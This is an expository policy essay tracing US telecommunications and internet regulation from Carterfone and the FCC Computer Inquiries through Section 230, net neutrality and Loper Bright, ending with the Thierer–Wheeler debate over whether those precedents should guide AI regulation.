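Turning this principle into a workable system took another seven years. AT&T's replacement tariff still let only the company supply the ordinary dial telephone, and the FCC received complaints that this defied its decision. State regulators also resisted. In April 1973 their national association and seventeen state commissions reported on 1,523 cases of trouble with customers' own equipment and concluded that the equipment had harmed service quality. History of Computer Communications notes that the regulators had to ask AT&T for the data, and that AT&T hoped the Carterfone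 decision would be reversed.

In 1975 the FCC adopted Part 68 of its rules, which set technical limits in advance. A manufacturer could register a device that met them, and customers could then plug it in without asking the telephone company. Oxman (1999), in *The FCC and the Unregulation of the Internet*, argues that the internet probably could not have developed without Part 68. Oxman was a lawyer at the FCC and had some reason to judge it generously, but the rules clearly made it easier for households to buy and use a modem.

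### Computer I: two kinds of machine

The FCC opened its first Computer Inquiry in 1966, three years before researchers linked the first four computers of the network that became the internet. Businesses were already using telephone lines to run programs on distant computers. The FCC wanted to know whether the firms that sold this service were communications companies under the 1934 Act. It also worried that telephone companies might enter the business themselves and overcharge rivals for the lines that every data-processing firm needed, or use income from telephone customers to subsidise their computer services.

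The inquiry had an effect before it produced any rules. Computer firms had complained that AT&T charged for at least three minutes per call, although data usually travelled in short bursts. Oxman reports that AT&T voluntarily cut the minimum to one minute in early 1970.

The FCC issued its final decision, known as Computer I, in March 1971. Cannon (2003), in *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries*, describes it as an attempt to separate, by technology, the computers that ran communications networks from those at the ends of telephone lines that people used to process data. The FCC left data processing unregulated because the market was already competitive and easy to enter. A telephone company could offer data processing only through a separate affiliate, and it had to give competitors the same quality of service, maintenance and delivery times as the affiliate.

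This division failed because one computer could do both jobs. The FCC had defined data processing to include storing, retrieving and sorting information, as distinct from switching calls or messages. But a computer that relays a message can also store it until the recipient asks for it, or convert it into a format that another kind of computer can read. Samet, a professor writing during the FCC's next inquiry, observed that carriers were now using computers for more than carrying calls and messages. The advocacy group Public Knowledge points out in an informal history of the rules that telephone companies also needed computers to manage their own networks. As carriers installed more computers, it became harder to say which were for data processing and which were for communications.

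### Computer II: basic and enhanced services

The FCC began again in 1976, and in 1980 it adopted a different approach, known as Computer II. It classified services by what the customer received, regardless of the machinery behind them. "Basic service" meant pure transmission, in which a message came out the same as it went in. A carrier could use computers to provide it, as long as they only converted the message into electronic form and back. A provider that did anything more, such as altering the message or letting the customer interact with stored information, was selling an "enhanced service". Common-carrier duties applied only to basic services.

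Dial-up internet access in the late 1990s shows how this worked. A household typically paid about $20 a month for a telephone line and slightly less to an internet service provider. To open a web page, its modem called the provider's local number, as a person would. The telephone company provided a basic service, carrying the signal to the provider's modems without altering it, whatever its content. The provider supplied an enhanced service. Its computers translated the data into the format used on the internet, requested the page from wherever it was stored, and sent it back down the line. Oxman compares the telephone line to an oil pipeline and the provider to a refinery.

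The telephone company therefore had to carry these calls on fair terms, and to sell lines to the provider at its published rates, even if it ran a competing internet service. The provider had no such duties. It also did not have to pay the access charges that long-distance companies paid for using local networks, because the FCC had exempted enhanced services in the early 1980s.

Under what Oxman calls "unregulation", internet providers were free to compete only because the FCC strictly regulated the telephone companies whose lines they used. If a telephone company could have refused their calls, it could have decided who was allowed to sell internet access.

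### Computer III: the same line with looser safeguards

Computer III, which the FCC opened in 1985 and decided in 1986, kept the distinction between basic and enhanced services but dropped the requirement that telephone companies run their enhanced services through a separate business. The FCC relied instead on accounting rules and similar controls, which it had come to think could prevent unfair competition. A telephone company could now sell voicemail, for example, from within its regulated business, but it still had to offer the underlying transmission to its rivals on the same published terms.

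A federal appeals court sent the order back and told the FCC to explain more fully why it had dropped the separation. The agency was still adjusting the requirements in 1998. Cannon concludes that the three inquiries certainly contributed to the internet's success, though nobody can know how much without seeing the same period under different rules.

### Congress fixes the categories

Congress did not overhaul the 1934 Act until the Telecommunications Act of 1996, as FindLaw's *Communications Law and Regulation* notes. The new statute included two definitions that closely resembled the FCC's categories. A "telecommunications service" offers the public, for a fee, the transmission of information between points the user chooses, "without change in the form or content". An "information service" offers the ability to store, process, retrieve or otherwise handle information by means of telecommunications.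 Only companies selling telecommunications services were common carriers.

Dial-up access fitted these definitions easily. In 1998 the FCC said that internet access was an information service and classified DSL, a faster way of sending data over telephone wires, as a telecommunications service. The two positions were consistent because one company usually supplied the line and another supplied the access.

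Cable companies combined the two, selling internet access over their own lines as a single product, and the statute was unclear about how to classify it. In March 2002 the FCC classified it as purely an information service. According to WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Classification of Cable Modem Service* (2005), the agency added that cable companies had never been subject to the Computer Inquiries' rule about selling transmission separately. An independent internet provider could therefore insist on using a telephone company's lines but not a cable company's.

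The dispute reached the Supreme Court, where it depended on what it means to "offer" something. *Supreme Court Says Broadband Cable Lines Need Not Be Shared* (2005), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, illustrates the two readings with a car and a pizza. Someone who buys a car gets many components but thinks of them as one product, while a restaurant that delivers pizza offers both pizza and delivery. The FCC thought cable internet was a single product, like the car.

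In *National Cable & Telecommunications Assn. v. Brand X Internet Services* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the FCC's reading of the statute because the statute was ambiguous and the reading was reasonable. Under a 1984 precedent called *Chevron*, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have read it differently. The Court added that an agency could later change its interpretation if it explained why. It could even adopt a reading that a court had already rejected, unless that court had found the statute unambiguous. Justice Antonin Scalia objected in dissent that this allowed executive officials to reverse judges.

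The FCC soon gave the same classification to broadband over telephone wires and, in 2007, to mobile broadband. This removed common-carrier duties from internet access altogether, but under *Brand X* a future FCC could bring them back.

### Net neutrality and three changes of classification

The FCC wanted to bring some of them back because of net neutrality, the principle that a broadband company should not block or slow websites because of their content or its own commercial deals. The agency first tried to enforce this without making broadband companies common carriers, but the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against it in 2010 and again in 2014, when it held that only common carriers could be subject to such rules.

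In 2015, under President Obama, the FCC therefore reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service. Under President Trump, it reversed that decision in an order adopted in December 2017, which courts date to 2018. In April 2024, under President Biden, it restored the 2015 classification. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the 2015 and 2017 orders under *Chevron*, although they interpreted the same words in opposite ways. Each change followed a change of president, and Congress had not amended the definitions.

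In June 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright*, so judges now had to decide for themselves what a statute meant. Broadband companies had already challenged the FCC's 2024 order, and the case had gone to the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit. In January 2025, three judges there ruled in *In re MCP No. 185* that broadband was an information service and set the order aside. They decided that *Brand X* did not bind them, because it had approved only the FCC's 2002 ruling on cable, but they read the statute themselves and reached the same classification.

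The judges relied on the phrase "offering of a capability". A broadband company gives its customers the ability to retrieve information from companies that store films or run search engines, even if it does neither itself. The FCC replied that this would make an ordinary telephone call an information service too, since a caller can get information from whoever answers. The judges answered that "information" here meant data stored on a computer, not conversation. The FCC had also pointed to voicemail, which does involve stored data, but the judges treated it as an extra that did not change the nature of telephone service.

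They also argued from history that Congress, having based its definitions on Computer II, must have meant internet access to count as an enhanced service. That is a reasonable account of dial-up providers. It is less obvious for a modern broadband company, which provides internet access but also carries the data to and from the home, as the telephone company used to do. In 1980 the FCC had treated these as separate services and made the carrier sell transmission on fair terms. After the ruling, a company that does both has no federal common-carrier duties for either.

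The ruling on mobile broadband shows more clearly how much discretion the FCC had lost. A 1993 provision made a mobile service a common carrier if it connected to "the public switched network", which then meant the telephone network. The FCC had updated its definition to include internet addresses as well as telephone numbers. The judges ruled that the FCC could not change the original meaning to adapt to new technology.

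When Computer I's division between machines stopped working, the FCC was able to replace it with a better one. After 1996, the FCC could only move services between two categories that Congress had fixed. While *Chevron* lasted, courts allowed this, and the classification of broadband depended on who had won the last presidential election. The end of *Chevron* gave that decision to the courts. This may be more stable for companies that build networks, but if the categories stop fitting the technology, only Congress can rewrite them.

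The courts had also played a part before 1996, in the Hush-A-Phone and Computer III cases. The Sixth Circuit's ruling left state net neutrality laws in force, as Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality* reported. The full court refused to rehear the case in March 2025. That August, the public interest groups that had defended the federal rules said they would not ask the Supreme Court to restore them, according to Law360's *In re*.

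### How long each rule took

| FCC decision | Proceeding opened | Decided | First changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carterfone: customers may attach harmless devices | October 1966 | June 1968 | 1975, when registration began under Part 68 |
| Computer I: communications and data-processing machines | 1966 | March 1971 | 1980 |
| Computer II: basic and enhanced services | 1976 | 1980 | 1986 |
| Computer III: accounting rules replace separate affiliates | 1985 | 1986 | 1998 at the latest |
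| Cable internet access is an information service | September 2000 | March 2002 | 2015 |

The Carterfone decision took effect on 29 July 1968, about 21 months after the FCC ordered the hearing but nine years after Carter began selling the device. Manufacturers waited until 1975 for a general registration system, sixteen years after those first sales. The cable ruling took eighteen months, and the litigation over it continued for more than three years afterward.

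Congress was far slower to revise its own work, leaving the 1934 Act without an overhaul for 62 years. The Sixth Circuit was still applying the 1996 definitions almost 29 years after Congress wrote them. The FCC voted to repeal its 2015 order less than three years after issuing it. The 2024 order appeared in the Federal Register on 22 May, and the Sixth Circuit suspended it ten weeks later, on 1 August.

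## The internet in the 1990s and the choice of light regulation

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 fixed the FCC's service categories and dealt mostly with telephone, cable and broadcasting companies. It forced the local telephone monopolies to open their networks to competitors, and the FCC needed hundreds of pages of rules to implement this. Congress and President Clinton chose light-touch regulation for the internet, so they wrote few rules specifically for the industry and relied on markets, self-regulation and general law. People now cite that choice in arguments about AI laws, as a success if they want few and as a mistake if they want more.

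### What legislators knew in 1995

In Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026) of a Senate hearing on the Act's thirtieth anniversary, Senator Brian Schatz recalls a time of dial-up modems, pagers and paper maps. When Representative Christopher Cox listed the leading online companies for the House in August 1995, he named Prodigy, CompuServe, America Online and "the new Microsoft network". Companies like these sold subscriptions to email, news and message boards. Google was founded three years later, and Facebook more than eight years later.

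Legislators did foresee some harms and worried most about pornography reaching children, but they disagreed about who should stop it. Senator James Exon wanted criminal penalties for people who sent children indecent material. Cox and another representative, Ron Wyden, wanted parents and internet companies to do the filtering. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) quotes Cox as telling the House that he did not want "a Federal Computer Commission with an army of bureaucrats". The House backed Cox and Wyden by 420 votes to 4. Congress then enacted both approaches in a part of the 1996 Act called the Communications Decency Act.

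### Why filtering was risky for online companies

Under American libel law, a newspaper that prints somebody else's false accusation is as liable as if it had made the accusation itself. A newsagent who sells the paper is liable only if he knew about the libel or had reason to know. In the early 1990s judges had to decide whether an online service was more like the newspaper or the newsagent.

In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge in New York treated CompuServe like a newsagent. CompuServe carried a newsletter called Rumorville, which an outside firm uploaded and subscribers could read at once. The judge thought CompuServe had no more editorial control over the newsletter than a library has over its books, so the company could not be liable for a libel it knew nothing about.

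Prodigy did worse in court because it had done more to moderate its message boards. It used software to screen messages for offensive language and appointed "board leaders" to delete posts that broke its guidelines. Stratton Oakmont, a securities firm whose founders later pleaded guilty to fraud, sued Prodigy over anonymous posts on a message board about investing. Prodigy argued that it could not read every message. In May 1995 a New York judge ruled in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* that the company's "conscious choice" to control content made it a publisher.

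A company that deleted some offensive posts therefore risked liability for everything it missed, while one that deleted nothing was safe until somebody complained. Cox called the ruling backward.

### The two protections in Section 230

Cox and Wyden's amendment became Section 230 of the Communications Act. Under its first protection, nobody who provides or uses an online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. The second protects a service from liability for removing, in good faith, material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or otherwise objectionable.

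Suppose a diner posts a false claim on a review site that a restaurant has rats. The restaurant can sue the diner but not the site. If the site deletes the post as harassment, the second protection applies if the diner sues. If the site's own staff wrote the false claim, Section 230 does not protect the site, because it created the information itself. At the 2026 hearing, Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs an AI policy group, similarly argued that AI companies would not have the same protection, because their products generate text instead of hosting other people's, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Lawmakers Appear Opposed to Full Section 230 Repeal* (2026).

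Section 230 has never protected anyone from federal criminal law or copyright claims. It does override, or preempt, inconsistent state law. The House had also voted to deny the FCC any authority under the Act to regulate the internet, but House and Senate negotiators removed that provision. The aim survived only as a statement of policy in the United States Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, where Congress declares that it wants a competitive internet market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation".

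### Reno v. ACLU removes the other half

Exon's part of the Communications Decency Act was heavy regulation. It set a penalty of up to two years in prison for knowingly sending indecent messages to anyone under eighteen, or displaying "patently offensive" material where minors could see it. A federal judge blocked part of it a week after Clinton signed the Act.

In *Reno v. ACLU*, in June 1997, the Supreme Court struck down the indecency provisions for violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Most people who posted online could not tell how old their readers were, so to be safe they would have had to withhold material that adults had a right to see.

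Congress had passed a criminal ban along with Section 230, which shielded companies that filtered voluntarily. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in *Reno*, but nobody had challenged Section 230, so it stayed in force. The light regulation of online speech that later writers attribute to Congress was therefore partly the Court's doing. Congress tried again in 1998 with the narrower Child Online Protection Act, but the courts kept that from taking effect too.

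### How Zeran widened the shield

In April 1995 somebody posted an advertisement on America Online for T-shirts celebrating the Oklahoma City bombing, which had just killed 168 people. The advertisement listed the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts, with instructions to ask for Ken. Zeran began to receive threats and asked America Online to remove the advertisement. It did, but a similar one replaced it.

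Zeran sued the company for negligence. He accepted that Section 230 prevented the court from treating America Online as a publisher, but argued that it was still a distributor, like a newsagent, and that he had told it about the false advertisement. In November 1997 the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit rejected this argument. The judges held that a distributor is just one kind of publisher, so Section 230 protected both. They also predicted that if a complaint were enough to make a company liable, companies would get enormous numbers of complaints and would delete whatever anyone objected to.

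The prediction was sensible, but the statute mentions only publishers and speakers. Congress had said it meant to overrule *Stratton Oakmont*, and Cox had praised *Cubby*, in which the judge left distributors liable for what they knew about. *Zeran* went further and protected a company that knew a post was false and left it up. The Congressional Research Service notes that other appeals courts largely adopted *Zeran*'s reasoning, and that Justice Clarence Thomas later called the result "a far cry" from a modest reading of the text.

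### The 1997 Framework for Global Electronic Commerce

On 1 July 1997 the Clinton White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, its policy for internet business. Eighteen federal agencies had worked on it under Ira Magaziner, a senior adviser to the president. The law firm Wiley, Rein & Fielding, in *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997), reported that Magaziner described it as a government commitment not to act.

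The Framework had five principles. The private sector should lead, and industries should regulate themselves where possible. Governments should avoid undue restrictions on online trade. Where they had to step in, they should aim for a legal environment that was predictable, minimal, consistent and simple. They should not assume that sixty years of rules for telephones, radio and television would fit the internet. Finally, the law should be consistent across borders.

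The White House favoured light regulation partly because of the pacing problem. It expected regulations to be out of date by the time they were enacted, especially if they named particular technologies. Alarmed writers on AI draw the opposite conclusion from the same problem.

The Framework was not a statute, but Clinton issued a directive ordering the heads of federal agencies to follow its principles (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997). It was also a negotiating position abroad. RFE/RL (1997), an American-funded broadcaster, reported that Clinton told an audience of computer executives he would seek a worldwide ban on discriminatory taxes, tariffs and unnecessary regulations for internet trade.

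The document was only partly "non-regulatory". The White House wanted stronger copyright protection, a uniform commercial code for online contracts, and action against fraud and deceptive selling. It supported encryption systems that would let the police recover the keys to coded messages. It preferred self-regulation on privacy, but warned that the government would reconsider if industry did not protect people's data, particularly children's.

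### The Internet Tax Freedom Act

In the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which Clinton signed on 21 October 1998, Congress took up the Framework's call for no new internet taxes. For three years, states and cities could not introduce taxes on internet access, such as a sales tax on a household's monthly internet bill. They also could not impose taxes that discriminated against online trade, such as a higher tax on a book bought from a website than on the same book from a shop. States that already taxed access could continue.

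This law left ordinary sales taxes alone, though people often credit it with making online shopping tax-free. Online shops often avoided collecting those taxes because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1992 that a state could not make a seller collect its sales tax unless the seller had a physical presence there. The Court overturned that rule in 2018.

The moratorium shows how sunset clauses can work in practice. Congress extended it in 2001, 2004 and 2007, twice after letting it lapse, and then several times for short periods. In February 2016 it made the moratorium permanent, though by then internet access was no longer a young industry that a few state taxes might stifle. Each deadline let Congress reconsider whether the law was still justified, but the companies and customers who benefited could also use it to defend the law. A temporary moratorium on state AI laws would probably have a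 similar history.

### Rules for copyright and children's privacy

Congress also regulated the internet quite firmly in 1998. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Clinton signed a week after the tax moratorium, made it illegal to break the digital locks on films, music and software. It also protected websites from claims over material that their users had copied, but a site loses that protection if it fails to meet certain conditions, including promptly removing the material when the copyright owner sends a proper notice.

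This is close to the rule that Zeran wanted for false advertisements. Since 1998 a film studio has been able to make a website choose between deleting a pirated clip and risking a lawsuit, while a person harmed by a false post usually cannot. Some of the Fourth Circuit's fears have also come true under the copyright system, since people send false notices to remove material they dislike, and cautious websites often comply. Still, large websites built on users' uploads grew under that system, so a duty to respond to complaints did not make such businesses impossible.

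The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act was part of the same spending law as the tax moratorium. The operator of a website aimed at children under thirteen, or one who knows that a user is under thirteen, must get a parent's consent before collecting the child's personal information. Congress left the details to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. Many social networks responded by refusing accounts to anyone under thirteen, so many children lied about their age to sign up.

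### How little Congress has changed Section 230

Congress has amended Section 230 only twice. In 1998 it required online services to tell customers about parental controls. In 2018 it passed a law known as FOSTA, which removed protection in certain civil and criminal cases about sex trafficking and prostitution, and also made it a crime to run a website with the intent to promote prostitution.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 worked around Section 230 instead of changing it. It bans people from publishing intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without the subject's consent, and requires platforms to remove them when a victim asks.

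Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill to repeal Section 230 in December 2025, but few senators at a hearing in March 2026 wanted full repeal. Ted Cruz, who had once called for it, now feared that repeal would lead platforms to delete more speech to avoid lawsuits. Lima-Strong found no sign of agreement on a smaller change either.

Legislators have also argued over whether platforms should owe children a "duty of care", a legal duty to take reasonable steps to protect them from harms such as eating disorders and sexual exploitation. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) describes the two chambers' rival bills. The House passed a package without the duty in June 2026, and a Senate committee approved a version with it in August, according to Common Dreams' *Senate Panel Advances Kids Online Safety Package Despite Civil Liberties Concerns*.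 Aaro's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough* (2026) reports that in early November nearly every state attorney general was still urging Congress to pass legislation.

Judges have changed the law more than Congress has. Mondaq's *Can An Algorithm Commit A Tort?* describes a split among appeals courts over whether Section 230 covers the software social media companies use to choose what each person sees. The Fourth Circuit refused to hold Meta, which owns Facebook, liable for recommending racist material to a man who later committed a mass shooting. The judges accepted that Facebook steered such material towards receptive users for profit, but said only Congress could limit Section 230's protection. The Third Circuit ruled in 2024 that some of TikTok's recommendations could count as the company's own conduct, which Section 230 does not protect.

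In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, ruled that a company that loses a Section 230 argument early in a case cannot appeal immediately. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, objects that the law's main value was ending hopeless cases before a defendant had spent a fortune on lawyers. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, makes the same complaint for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. She points out that smaller services, unlike Meta, cannot afford years of litigation.

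### How much of the later record the law explains

In 1997 the White House predicted that internet commerce might total tens of billions of dollars by the turn of the century. In 2025 Meta alone had revenue of $201 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

Section 230 deserves some of the credit for this growth, at least among companies that publish what their users write. The legal scholar David Ardia found that, up to September 2009, judges decided almost all federal Section 230 cases before trial. A small website could therefore host millions of comments without employing anybody to check them for libel. But the law does little to explain the success of companies that sell software or their own goods, and the industry was growing before the Framework was written. The industry also depended on strict FCC rules that made telephone companies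 carry internet calls.

Europe is the usual comparison. Masnick (2026), in *The EU Wants To Grow Homegrown Tech*, quotes an article in The Economist that blames decades of over-regulation for Europe's dependence on American technology firms. That may be part of the explanation, but from 2000 the European Union also shielded websites from liability for their users' posts, as long as they removed illegal material once they knew about it. American firms also had a larger single market, a common language and much more venture capital, and no experiment can separate these causes.

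The industry's concentration in a few firms is harder to blame on Section 230, which protects a hobbyist's message board as fully as it protects Facebook. Doctorow (2026), in *Without CDA 230, Facebook will own the internet forever*, argues that repeal would make concentration worse, because small communities are the most vulnerable to legal threats. Social networks tend towards concentration anyway, since people join the one their friends use. Light regulation also never exempted internet companies from competition law. Brannon and Gallo (2021), in *Congressional Approaches on Section 230 and Related Legislation*, list antitrust among the general laws that apply to them. American officials could have stopped Facebook from buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, but they allowed both purchases.

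The loss of privacy is more clearly connected to the choices of the 1990s, though not to Section 230. Slashdot's *Should the Government Have Regulated the Early Internet* relays an argument by the writer Nicholas Carr, who blames the 1996 Act for erasing an old distinction between private messages and broadcasting. His example is Google's 2004 announcement that it would scan the contents of Gmail messages. But Section 230 concerns liability for other people's information, not what a company does with its customers' data. The better explanation is that the White House asked industry to regulate itself and threatened to step in if that failed, but Congress never passed a general privacy law for adults. Ignorance is a poor excuse, because the White House had described the danger quite accurately in 1997.

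Social media's harms to teenagers are a mixed case. Nobody in 1996 had seen software that tracks a child's habits and picks the next video to keep her watching, and one appeals judge wrote in 2019 that Section 230 now covered activities "undreamt of in 1996". The law has blocked many suits over what users post. But ITIF (2021), a technology policy think tank, argues that most complaints about hateful or false political speech are really complaints about the First Amendment. Much of that speech is legal, so repealing Section 230 would not let the people it targets sue over it.

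Addictive design is different, because a company chooses its own notifications and endless feeds. In 2023 a group of states sued Meta, alleging that it had designed its apps to be addictive to children, hidden the risks, and collected data on children under thirteen in breach of the 1998 privacy law. Meta denied the allegations but settled in August 2026, in the second week of the trial. According to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026), Meta will pay up to $17 billion over ten years and limit users under eighteen to two hours a day by default.

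The payments average at most $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue. The changes to its apps may matter more, and a Stanford law professor told NPR that some of them would have been hard to achieve through legislation. The states obtained them under consumer protection law and a 1998 statute, while Section 230 was still in force. That weakens the claim that Section 230 prevented any legal remedy for the harms. It also shows how slow general law can be without a specific rule.

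### How long each measure took

| Measure | Proposed | Adopted | Took effect | First revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on sending minors indecent material | February 1995 | February 1996 | Courts blocked it | Struck down June 1997 |
| Section 230 | August 1995 | February 1996 | At once | October 1998, slightly; April 2018, to narrow the shield |
| Internet Tax Freedom Act | March 1997 | October 1998 | At once | November 2001 |
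| Copyright takedown rules | July 1997 | October 1998 | At once | No major revision |
| Children's Online Privacy Protection Act | July 1998 | October 1998 | April 2000 | 2013, when stricter FTC rules took effect |

Congress can act quickly. It passed Section 230, which overruled *Stratton Oakmont*, less than nine months after that decision, and it passed the children's privacy law about three months after the bill was introduced. Both laws lasted for decades. The FTC could update the privacy rules without new legislation, but no agency was in charge of Section 230, and Congress did not narrow the immunity it grants until 22 years after passing it.

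In 2021, the Wall Street Journal published the first major reports from inside Meta on harms to teenagers. The states sued in 2023, and the settlement came in 2026. A thirteen-year-old who was on Instagram when the reports appeared turned eighteen in the year of the settlement and was too old for the new time limits.

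## Whether AI resembles the telephone and the early internet

Adam Thierer and Tom Wheeler have worked on communications policy for decades, and both look to the 1990s for guidance on AI. Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, believes that light regulation made American technology companies the strongest in the world. Wheeler chaired the FCC when it made broadband companies common carriers in 2015. He believes that the government greatly harmed everybody else by letting technology companies write their own rules, and that it is about to repeat the mistake.

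### Thierer and permissionless innovation

Thierer argues for permissionless innovation, the principle that people should be free to build and sell something new without asking permission, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to show why. The opposite is the precautionary principle, under which the inventor has to show that the invention is safe. In the R Street Institute's *The Policy Origins of the Digital Revolution* (2024), Thierer credits Clinton's 1997 Framework with making permissionless innovation American policy. He wants Congress to adopt it for AI too, reject any new AI agency or licensing scheme, and repeal old rules that hinder innovation.

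His main evidence is the size of the digital economy, which accounted for $2.6 trillion of value added in 2022, about a tenth of American GDP. He also denies that AI would go unregulated. His testimony to a House subcommittee, *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership* (Thierer, 2025), lists existing laws on consumer protection, civil rights, product recalls and defective products. For example, a bank that refuses loans to black applicants breaks the same law whether software or staff make the decision.

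Jamison (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30*. He says Congress wrote the 1996 Act around distinctions, such as the one between local and long-distance calls, that digital technology was already erasing. He expects an AI agency to repeat the mistake and freeze a fast-changing industry in place. Reed Hundt, who chaired the FCC when the Act passed, argues in the same volume for an Artificial Intelligence Commission. He points out that Congress created a new agency after the railway boom, after the rise of radio and after the atomic bomb, though he admits that nuclear regulators did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Hundt agrees with Jamison that the Act's categories soon went out of date.

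### Wheeler's plan for an agile regulator

In Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* (2019), Wheeler compared fear of AI with earlier panics, such as an Ohio school board's claim that the steam railway was a device of Satan. He argued that legislators eventually controlled railways by regulating fares and worker safety rather than tracks and switches. He likened regulating AI itself to regulating the wind, and said laws should instead address particular effects, such as monopoly or the loss of privacy.

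Regulators have sometimes dealt with a harmful effect by regulating equipment. In 1893 Congress ordered railways to fit automatic couplers and better brakes because workers were losing hands and lives joining wagons together. The FCC's Part 68 rules likewise set technical limits for telephones and modems. This approach works when engineers know which part causes the harm, but with AI they often do not.

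By the time Wheeler wrote *The three challenges of AI regulation* (2023) for Brookings, ChatGPT had appeared and he was more worried about speed. He called this the Red Queen problem, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run as fast as she can to stay where she is. He argued that American agencies had copied the management of early twentieth-century factories, where bosses dictated exactly how to do each task. Technology companies now work in short cycles and change course as they learn, and he wants their regulator to do the same.

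Wheeler thinks different harms need different responses. Fraud and discrimination are already illegal, so agencies mainly need to enforce the law, even when a scammer uses AI to clone a voice from three seconds of audio. Congress still has to write the rules on privacy and market power that it failed to write for internet companies. Nobody can list the new harms that AI will bring, so he wants a specialist agency that can respond as they appear.

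Companies would also owe the public a duty of care, like the one legislators have debated for children on social media. A firm selling voice-cloning software would have to consider how scammers might use it to impersonate relatives before anyone was harmed. The agency would turn this duty into codes of conduct. It would publish a report on a problem and set a deadline for a group from industry, government and civil society to draft a code. The agency would edit, approve and enforce the code, while an advisory group monitored the results and looked for new problems.

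One of Wheeler's precedents is the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes standards for the power grid under federal supervision. Its binding standards were slow to arrive. A blackout in August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people, Congress authorised binding standards two years later, and the first ones took effect in June 2007. An established agency could move faster, but Congress has not created the one Wheeler wants.

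Altman and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, had proposed that the new agency license powerful models. Wheeler objected that licences protect the companies that already hold them, because a newcomer has to win over a regulator before it can compete for customers, and large companies are better at influencing regulators. He saw a possible role for some licensing but did not want to rely on it. His codes have a similar weakness, since the largest companies can also send the most experts to the drafting group.

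Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2024), in *Former FCC Chair Tom Wheeler on AI Regulation*, asked Wheeler why a technology with so many uses should have a single regulator, when there is no department of computers. Wheeler replied that the Food and Drug Administration, for example, should still handle AI in medical devices, and that the new AI agency would lend it experts. He doubted that existing agencies could regulate AI on their own. At the FCC he had worked under a 1934 statute, written before television broadcasting, that Congress had last updated when "the internet was AOL".

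The writer Nicholas Carr thinks Congress ignored a better precedent, the regulation of radio. According to The Hedgehog Review's *Taking Tech to Task*, early radio was a free-for-all, and useless chatter disrupted the rescue when the Titanic sank in April 1912. That August, Congress required operators to have licences. Carr thinks Congress should have developed public-interest rules for the internet in the early 1990s. In *Who can save us from social media?*, Carr (2025) argues that it may now be too late, because the platforms took hold faster than people noticed their harmful effects.

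Radio is a risky model for governing AI. The New Atlantis' *A response to "How to Fix Social Media" by Nicholas Carr* argues that the "public interest" in broadcasting was a legal fiction that a small group could define as it liked. An agency with power over what chatbots tell people about politics would be tempted to do the same.

### Whether AI has a bottleneck like the telephone line

Wheeler answers Thierer most directly in Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years?* (2026). He says the early internet flourished because the government had stopped the owners of older infrastructure from shutting newcomers out. The FCC made telephone companies carry internet calls, and a 1956 antitrust settlement opened AT&T's patents to other firms.

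He thinks AI companies now have a similar power to shut people out. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) describes AI as a stack, in which applications run on models, which run on cloud computing, which runs on chips. A company that controls one layer can squeeze the businesses that depend on it. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) gives the example of Windsurf, a coding tool. Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access to the Claude models in 2025 after reports that OpenAI might buy it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to stop providing its models to Cursor, a similar tool.

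Ramzanali and Wheeler want to ban companies that sell access to models from unfairly discriminating between customers on price, speed or quality, similar to the rule for common carriers. But a household in 1980 had one telephone company, while a software firm can choose between Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and cheaper open-weight models. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson called competition between developers of language models "pretty ferocious" (Broadband Breakfast, *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*, 2026). Wheeler acknowledges that this competition is squeezing their profit margins.

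Switching between models does cost money. In Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), Wheeler says hundreds of applications faced costly changes when OpenAI altered how they connected to an older model. He also cites research finding that closed models get about 80% of usage even though open ones are often cheaper. Switching costs give model providers an advantage, but a far weaker one than a telephone company had when it owned the only line into a customer's home.

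The comparison with the telephone monopoly works better for chips and computing power, where Ferguson also sees risks. Wheeler says three companies control about two-thirds of cloud computing capacity. This figure is a rough guide at best, because he applied it to the United States in Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025) and to the world a month later.

AI also differs from the early internet in how much money a newcomer needs. Thierer asks Congress to imagine an entrepreneur in a dorm room or garage who faces hundreds of different state rules. In 1996 she could have started a website with a computer and a telephone line, but a frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build, so she will probably build an application on somebody else's model. Rules that apply only to frontier developers would barely affect her, while rules for every AI application could put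 her out of business.

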